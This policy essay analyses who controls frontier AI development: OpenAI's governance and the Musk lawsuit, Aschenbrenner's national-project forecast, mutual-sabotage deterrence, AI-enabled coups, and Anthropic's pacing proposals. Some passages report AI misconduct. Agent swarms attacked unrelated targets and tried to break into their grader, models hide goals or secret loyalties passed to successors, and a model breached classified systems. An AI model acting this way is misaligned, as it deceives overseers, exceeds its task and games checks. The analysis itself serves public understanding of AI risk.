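The draft of OpenAI's 2018 charter that Altman showed Musk a week before its planned release commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A developer that sincerely believes it is racing only so that somebody careful will win should be glad to help a careful rival that is ahead.

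But the promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether any rival is careful and close enough, and a company with investors has strong reasons to decide that none is. The promise also works poorly when several companies are almost level, because none of them is clearly the one to help. The charter is still in force, and OpenAI still competes with all its rivals.

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Sutskever, who had questioned Altman's motives in 2017, voted for the dismissal. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

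It is unclear how much the dispute had to do with dangerous AI. Fortune (2023) cites a Reuters report that several researchers had written to the board warning of a new AI that could threaten humanity, but the board's public explanation concerned Altman's honesty. Testimony in 2026 gave that explanation some support. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

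The board handled the dismissal badly, giving employees almost no reason to take its side. But even a better explanation might not have been enough, because the employees held valuable shares and another employer was ready to hire them. In the 2017 talks, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, saying that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. In 2023 the staff could threaten to leave all at once, which gave them more power than the board had through its legal authority.

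### What the attorneys general required

In 2024 OpenAI planned to go further and end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state attorneys general could object: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Delaware law requires the attorney general, who is elected by a state of about a million people, to represent the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity."

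A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions." But OpenAI had already dropped its original plan in early May, after pressure from both attorneys general. In October they allowed a revised plan that turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

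The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how that control works. The foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create other shares that carry a vote for directors.

On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require precautions, including halting a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

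These terms are much stronger than what OpenAI first proposed, but they have gaps. Only Kolter and one other foundation director have to stay off the company's board, so the rest can sit on both boards and may end up supervising themselves. The strongest measure the agreement names is stopping a release, which would not prevent the company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The foundation can also give up its Class N shares if its board decides to. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for those shares. Bonta's office kept its right to go to court, but the agreement gives it no veto.

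Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did at least try in November 2023, when it removed the chief executive, but employees and investors forced it to reverse the decision. That failure mostly supports Weissman's doubts, and nothing in the new terms would stop employees and investors from doing the same again.

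### The trial and the owners

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity." He wanted a court to undo the restructuring and remove both of them. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he sought $150 billion in damages, while SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) gives a range of $79–134 billion.

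After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a nine-person jury found unanimously on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed those claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises. An antitrust claim remained open, and Musk said he would appeal.

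Musk testified that he had not understood the full change until 2023, but his emails make that hard to accept. Altman sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk's only recorded response was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. By October 2022 he was calling the company's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch."

The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors and the public. Engadget reported that Gonzalez Rogers had been reluctant to undo what the attorneys general had approved. Their agreement remains the main outside check on the company's structure.

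OpenAI has sold many shares since then. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon had committed $50 billion of that, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each. A further round in November reached $15 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that Microsoft held 27% after the restructuring. The December 2026 figures below are estimates that assume all the new money bought new shares and nothing else changed.

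| Holder | October 2025 | December 2026 (estimate) | Appoints directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% | Yes, all of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% | No |
| Employees and earlier investors | 47% | 40% | No |
| Buyers of new shares in 2026 | none | 15% | No |

The foundation also has rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, values its stake and those rights at $167 billion at the end of 2025. At the November valuation, a 22% stake alone would be worth about $275 billion. New share sales reduce the foundation's portion of the profits but not its power over appointments.

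OpenAI's investors have influence without votes because the company keeps needing their money. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд* reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It also forecasts a stock market listing in 2027. In the autumn OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion, but it cut the target after gauging investors' interest. If investors lose interest, the company will have to slow down even if its directors don't want to.

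When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, Altman published a post arguing that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI has distributed the use of AI, with about 100 million people paying for ChatGPT and many more using it free, but these users have no say in whether or how fast the company builds superintelligence.

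### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

OpenAI's founders arguably helped create the race they feared. They wanted a counterweight to a single company, but people who left OpenAI started several more. Musk launched xAI in 2023, and seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, according to KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies as well. The bidding for talent began immediately. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 the day after its launch, having heard that DeepMind was planning large counteroffers.

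The opposite reading is that AI would have come at about the same time anyway, under owners who cared less about safety. The emails contain good evidence for the claim about timing. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 chips, over 160 times as many as OpenAI. Karpathy thought that progress came mostly from computing power, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. Google researchers published the transformer the same year. A company with the chips, the method and the money would probably have built large language models before long. Drago's estimate that such choices brought general AI forward by decades therefore seems much too high, and a few years is more plausible.

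There is less evidence that other owners would have been more reckless. Google, which OpenAI's founders distrusted, had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but had kept it from the public, partly out of caution. ChatGPT then prompted Google to release one within four months.

A single leader could also have slowed down without being overtaken, whereas each of today's rivals can point to the others as a reason to keep going. But outside Google, only a government could have made it slow down, and one company would have held most of the power over development. Someone who fears that concentration of power more than rushed development can reasonably think that founding OpenAI was worth a faster race.

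Google's budgets and plans from before November 2022 would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI made advanced AI arrive sooner. If Google already intended to train much larger models and release a chatbot in 2023, OpenAI made little difference to the timing. If Google's plans grew suddenly after ChatGPT, OpenAI probably brought advanced AI closer. The lawsuit made OpenAI's private messages public, but no comparable record of Google's decisions has come out. Researchers could also measure how much progress other laboratories had made on similar models before those laboratories saw OpenAI's results. Work they began afterwards may be imitation, so it is poor evidence that they would have built such models without OpenAI's example.

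One can compare how much the companies care about safety by looking at what each gives up for it when its rivals do not. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release even if the company's rules permit it. If the committee blocked a very profitable model while competitors were selling similar ones, and the decision stood despite pressure from employees and investors, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI is a more careful owner of advanced AI than the companies it set out to beat.

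## Plans for a government-led AI project in the United States

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this as a sign that no company's internal rules can govern superintelligence. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that the US government would take charge instead. Fortune (2025) reports that the essay made him well known almost overnight. He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI.

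### A forecast with dates

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's belief that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" understood what was coming. In *IV. The Project*, his chapter on government, he writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the United States will have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether people like the idea or not. He therefore treats both the technology and who will control it as inevitable.

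Aschenbrenner draws an analogy to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects AI to alarm officials just as suddenly, perhaps after a model hacks critical systems by itself or somebody finds Chinese spies in the leading laboratories.

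Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would not have to nationalize anything. AI developers and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. They would join "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner doesn't want the project hidden from Congress, as the Manhattan Project was, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

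Security is central to his case. He thinks no company could protect a model's trained parameters if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. He also argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He writes that competing startups would rush through the most dangerous stage, while a single project with a lead over China could use part of that lead to make its systems safer. He doubts that regulation could keep up, because officials would face life-or-death decisions in a situation that changed every week.

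Aschenbrenner's forecast gradually turns into advice. "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better," he writes, because officials would need a couple of years to secure the sites and set up a working organization. That is a good reason to start early if the project is certain to happen, but if it isn't, people who follow his advice will help create what he says he is only predicting. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay has this effect, because treating AI as a national security issue makes a dangerous race more likely. The critique draws on Nathan Sears's work, which blamed the same focus on national security for humanity's failure to eliminate threats to its existence in the twentieth century.

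### The forecast in December 2026

| When | What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI outdoes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | Largely true, even in research mathematics |
| 2026/27 | Fear spreads in Washington | Partly true: new reviews and emergency orders |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | Companies merge, Congress provides trillions, the project begins | None of this has happened |
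| 2027/28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work | Ahead of schedule for software |
| 2028 to 2030 | An intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | Still to come |

Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in May in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of what Aschenbrenner wanted from politics had not happened, or the opposite had happened. His central prediction could still come true, because the window for the project runs to the end of 2028.

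But his assumption that officials would have to run AI development once they understood its military importance looks weaker than it did in 2024. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his technical forecasts as plausible and agrees that AI will be essential to military competition, but argues that a government takeover does not necessarily follow. Events in 2026 fit that view. Officials thought AI important enough to overrule a developer, yet they left private companies to build it and investors to pay for it.

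### Power without ownership

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in Persuasion that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Aschenbrenner had predicted a frightening demonstration of roughly this kind.

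President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review their most capable models before release (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*), but does not require them to get a license. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that the order is formally voluntary but still sets up many procedures, including classified NSA benchmarks for testing models.

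Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or its scaled-back public version, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

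According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), the letter warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Anthropic believed the immediate cause was a reported way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. The government ended the restrictions on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

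Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government had not published the directive when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a fair and transparent process. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but it is right that the process matters. A power to withdraw a model within hours would be valuable in an emergency, but without a published standard, officials could use it against a company for other reasons.

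The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that worry more concrete. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On March 4, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company that he was designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that no US company had publicly received this label before, and that the laws exist to protect military systems from enemy sabotage. The label prevents defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

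Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. A federal court in California blocked one of them on March 26, Newsmax reports, and in August Judge Rita Lin struck it down as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions. It held that the law in the case before it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the military needed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that honestly enforcing stated restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to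 ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not buying Claude. Soldiers can't depend on a system that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and voters did not elect Anthropic to set military policy. But the department could have just chosen another supplier. It also restricted what its contractors may use, which punished Anthropic for its contract terms, and other developers will notice. The surviving designation may also be the broader one. Newsmax reports that the law behind it could extend the blacklist to civilian agencies after a further review, though for now they can still use Anthropic's products.

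### One project or several

Security is the best argument for merging the companies, because export orders and procurement rules do not keep spies out of the laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's study, claims that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. It adds that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", but warns that such a project would not be easy to secure.

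A spy who wants the best American model needs to break into only one of several companies at the frontier. If three companies each have a 20% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A merged project would be safer even if it attracted enough extra spying to raise its own risk to 40%. But the government could also help protect the three companies without merging them. If that cut each company's risk to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 14%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same protection. With these invented numbers, most of the gain comes from the protection rather than the merger.

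A merger would also end the race among American companies. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, still count central control over safeguards as one of its advantages. But the project would exist to beat China, so its leaders could cite China as a reason not to slow down, just as companies now cite one another. China might speed up in response, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

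Barnett and Scher list seven things the project would have to do:

- stay ahead of other countries
- keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits in hardware or software
- keep control of its AI
- turn its lead into a decisive advantage
- prevent a seizure of power at home

If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would have only a 48% chance of succeeding at all of them. They are not fully independent, since good leadership would help with most of them, but the plan still depends on many things going right.

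With several developers, the government can compare their systems and change suppliers, researchers who object to one employer's conduct can work for another, and each company has a reason to expose its rivals' failures. But more organizations could also make a catastrophic mistake. A single careful developer would be better if the main danger is that a hurried developer loses control of superintelligence, while having several is safer if the main danger is that somebody uses AI to seize power.

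### How rivals might respond

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state sought a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise to use its AI peacefully, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. If it lost control of the AI, every other country would be in danger too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the standoff created by this threat of sabotage mutual assured AI malfunction, and think states could make it fairly stable.

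Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects and prepares ways to disrupt them.
2. It makes clear what it will not tolerate, above all AI research that runs with no human involvement.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the state starts with limited sabotage and signals that it is prepared to do more.
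4. If the rival continues, the sabotage becomes more severe and could eventually include physical attacks on data centers.
5. Expecting this, rivals choose slower and less dangerous methods.
6. Both sides gradually replace spying with agreed inspections, which could later support a treaty.

The threat of sabotage is credible for now. Large data centers give off so much heat that developers can't easily hide them underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a determined state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack, but a state sabotaging an AI project would act first, so it would not need to survive an attack or even admit responsibility.

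Wildeford criticizes the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he doubts that either country could gain a decisive lead, because China is probably only months behind the United States. They answer that recursive self-improvement could quickly turn a lead of months into an enormous one. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could forbid some earlier step if necessary. Forbidding an earlier step makes the plan more workable, but that step might look like ordinary research, so violations would be harder to recognize.

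Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that a state with poor intelligence about its rival would attack by mistake, as does Jason Ross Arnold. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. Hendrycks and Khoja are right, but a policy of sabotage makes it more likely that a false alarm will lead to an attack. Suppose that each of two states has a 1% chance every month of mistaking the other's ordinary training run for a forbidden one. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. It would therefore matter a great deal that the first response be small and easy to reverse.

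Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat may not deter anybody, because a state that gives up its program loses as much as one whose program is destroyed. This objection would be powerful if states had to give up AI altogether, but under the plan a state that avoids the forbidden research can keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that ignores the warnings might lose its data centers as well. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on defenses, which would slow it down.

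The risk of escalation is a harder objection to answer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising, partly because it slows both sides, but warns that it could lead to war. If projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid strengthening their defenses in ways that would alarm rivals. Barnett and Scher describe a narrow range of acceptable security, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for other governments to watch the project and damage it.

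Aschenbrenner's project could not meet that condition, because its main purpose is to keep China out. China would also take a secret, heavily guarded site as a sign that a bid for monopoly had begun, and most of its options for responding would be violent. The United States could avoid this by admitting inspectors, but it would give up much of the secrecy that justified the project.

### How a few people could seize power

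Aschenbrenner answers people who fear a powerful government by saying that American institutions have restrained it for centuries. He mentions courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why those restraints might not last. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. A ruler would no longer need their cooperation if AI could do their jobs.

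In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power quickly replaces soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide what the robots should do when the two conflict. The robots then sometimes follow illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Strikes and protests would also be much less effective if machines kept the economy and the government running.

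AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive might tell the AI systems that do its research to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until some of them ran military equipment. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Testers might not find such a loyalty, especially if the developer's technology was far ahead of theirs.

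The third mechanism is exclusive access. A small group that kept the best AI to itself could use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military systems. The group might not need to control the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions while other forces stayed out. Exclusive access would also make the other two mechanisms easier, for instance by helping a chief executive hide loyalties that nobody else could detect.

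All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, and the report's evidence is mostly plausible scenarios. The argument also applies to companies, so it supports Aschenbrenner's fear of chief executives as much as it undermines his solution. But Forethought considers the danger significantly higher when only one project is at the frontier, and advises governments not to centralize development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. If the project belonged to the executive branch, the president would command both the armed forces and the most capable AI.

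Forethought recommends several protections. Independent experts should check models for hidden loyalties, several groups should have access to the best systems, and militaries should buy AI from more than one supplier. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers should write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. Forethought acknowledges that a leader who was already powerful could remove some of these protections, so it wants them in place before AI can help much with a coup.

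Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved contract terms of the kind advised, which limited surveillance and autonomous weapons. The appeals court allowed the Pentagon to treat the company as a security risk for insisting on them. Developers may now hesitate to ask for similar terms. If Congress wrote such limits into law, they would apply to every supplier, and no company would have to defy the military to uphold them.

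### Which powers would move

The table compares the two plans with what the US government did in 2026.

| | National project | Mutual sabotage | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds it | President, with money from Congress | Developers, within limits that rival states enforce | Companies |
| How fast | Project leaders, watching China | Developers, slowed by fear of sabotage | Companies and investors |
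| Who builds it | Merged companies under government direction | Whoever builds it now | Companies |
| Who gains | The military first, businesses later | Mostly unchanged | Companies, though the executive can cut off customers |
| Who can stop it | President, or Congress by refusing money | Rival governments | The executive can force a model off the market |
| Main remaining checks | Congress, courts, allied governments | Fear of retaliation, later inspections | Courts, Congress, competing companies |

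A national project would move most of the five powers from companies to the executive branch. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. He also hopes that allies such as Britain and Japan would join the project and help restrain how the United States used it. They could restrain the United States only if they kept something the project needed, such as chip-making equipment, or had their own copies of the project's models.

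Under mutual sabotage, companies would still build advanced AI, but foreign governments could stop them. In the United States, the president and the intelligence agencies would decide when to attack a rival's project, probably in secret. Congress might learn of an attack only afterwards, and companies whose data centers were targeted in retaliation would have no say in the decision.

Under current practice companies keep most of the powers, but the executive has shown that it can withdraw a model from the public without a vote in Congress or a published reason. The courts do check the executive, but an emergency order can achieve its purpose before they act. The California court first blocked the designation 22 days after Hegseth's notice and later struck it down, while the export restrictions lasted only 18 days. A law could require the government to publish at least some of its reasons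 and to defend an emergency order before a judge within days.

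## Anthropic's policy of building AI while slowing its pace

Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable AI models and also campaigns to slow their development. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, justifies doing both by saying that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. He argues that a company that stays out has little influence over how others build it, while a careful company at the front can raise standards across the industry. He also believes that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, which limits how far he thinks American companies can slow down.

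### The race to the top

Amodei calls this influence on rivals a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he says he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

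On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that the companies have since given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Competition can also lower standards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company that slows down risks losing customers, investors and researchers every week, so no company wants to be the first to do it.

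Amodei admits a drawback of his strategy: the leading company has the most influence on the others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this concession, since a company in second place could raise standards without pushing the frontier forward. It is unknown how much influence that company would lose. The evidence from when OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise about evaluators doesn't help answer this, because Anthropic was at or near the front at the time.

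### From "inevitable" to "slow down"

In his 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace, Amodei wrote that market forces made the basic development of AI seem inevitable, but that people could do a great deal about the risks. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei focused on the dangers of AI but was no more hopeful about restraint. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the essay described humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, he believed at the time that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard,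 the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post scathing about Anthropic, reports that by June the company had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. A single unwilling rival would therefore release it from the promise. In September Amodei committed to outside evaluators without requiring rivals to do the same. Puel writes that no laboratory had previously committed to unilateral measures of this kind, though they were modest. Amodei still thinks somebody will build powerful AI, but he now thinks people can change how fast it arrives.

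### The September essay

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Coxon put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier,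 said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Employees who explain why they left can presumably raise a company's standards, if recruits can do so by explaining why they joined.

On September 12, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the beginning of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars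 of damage.

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody would have known how to use the time. He writes that studying the alignment of the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them how such behavior starts and how to prevent it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

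That argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for laws and inspections, which take years to set up and can be developed without a deceptive model to study. Governments could have begun work on them in 2023. Three years later, the employees complained in their letter that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

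1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
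3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In the meantime, he would keep chip controls and stop China from copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that this includes measures against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model.

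### Who agreed, and how far

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but said the details needed working through. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI was using internally.

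David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred to rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode about the essay, discusses Sacks's reply and the cancer cures that an 18-month pause might delay. Amodei answered in Part 2 that regulation should leave existing liability intact, but that liability alone is not enough. He is right about the largest risks. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost many times its value. For ordinary accidents, liability may work better than regulation, because a court can judge the harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict it.

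The governments whose cooperation Amodei needed were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the governance of AI. The accusation has some basis, because his plan asks China to accept limits while the United States tries to keep China behind. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

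### Five principles and a speed limit

On November 30, Amodei followed up with an outline for American legislation based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations that they license, test the models.
- All frontier developers admit embedded evaluators.
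- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as public releases. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for using it, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had faced such a decision in June, when the government forced its models off the market under an unpublished order.

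The speed limit is the newest of the five. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient, which is harmless. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds another, with no human intervening or understanding what happens. He doesn't think AI can do this yet but thinks it may soon, and says it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

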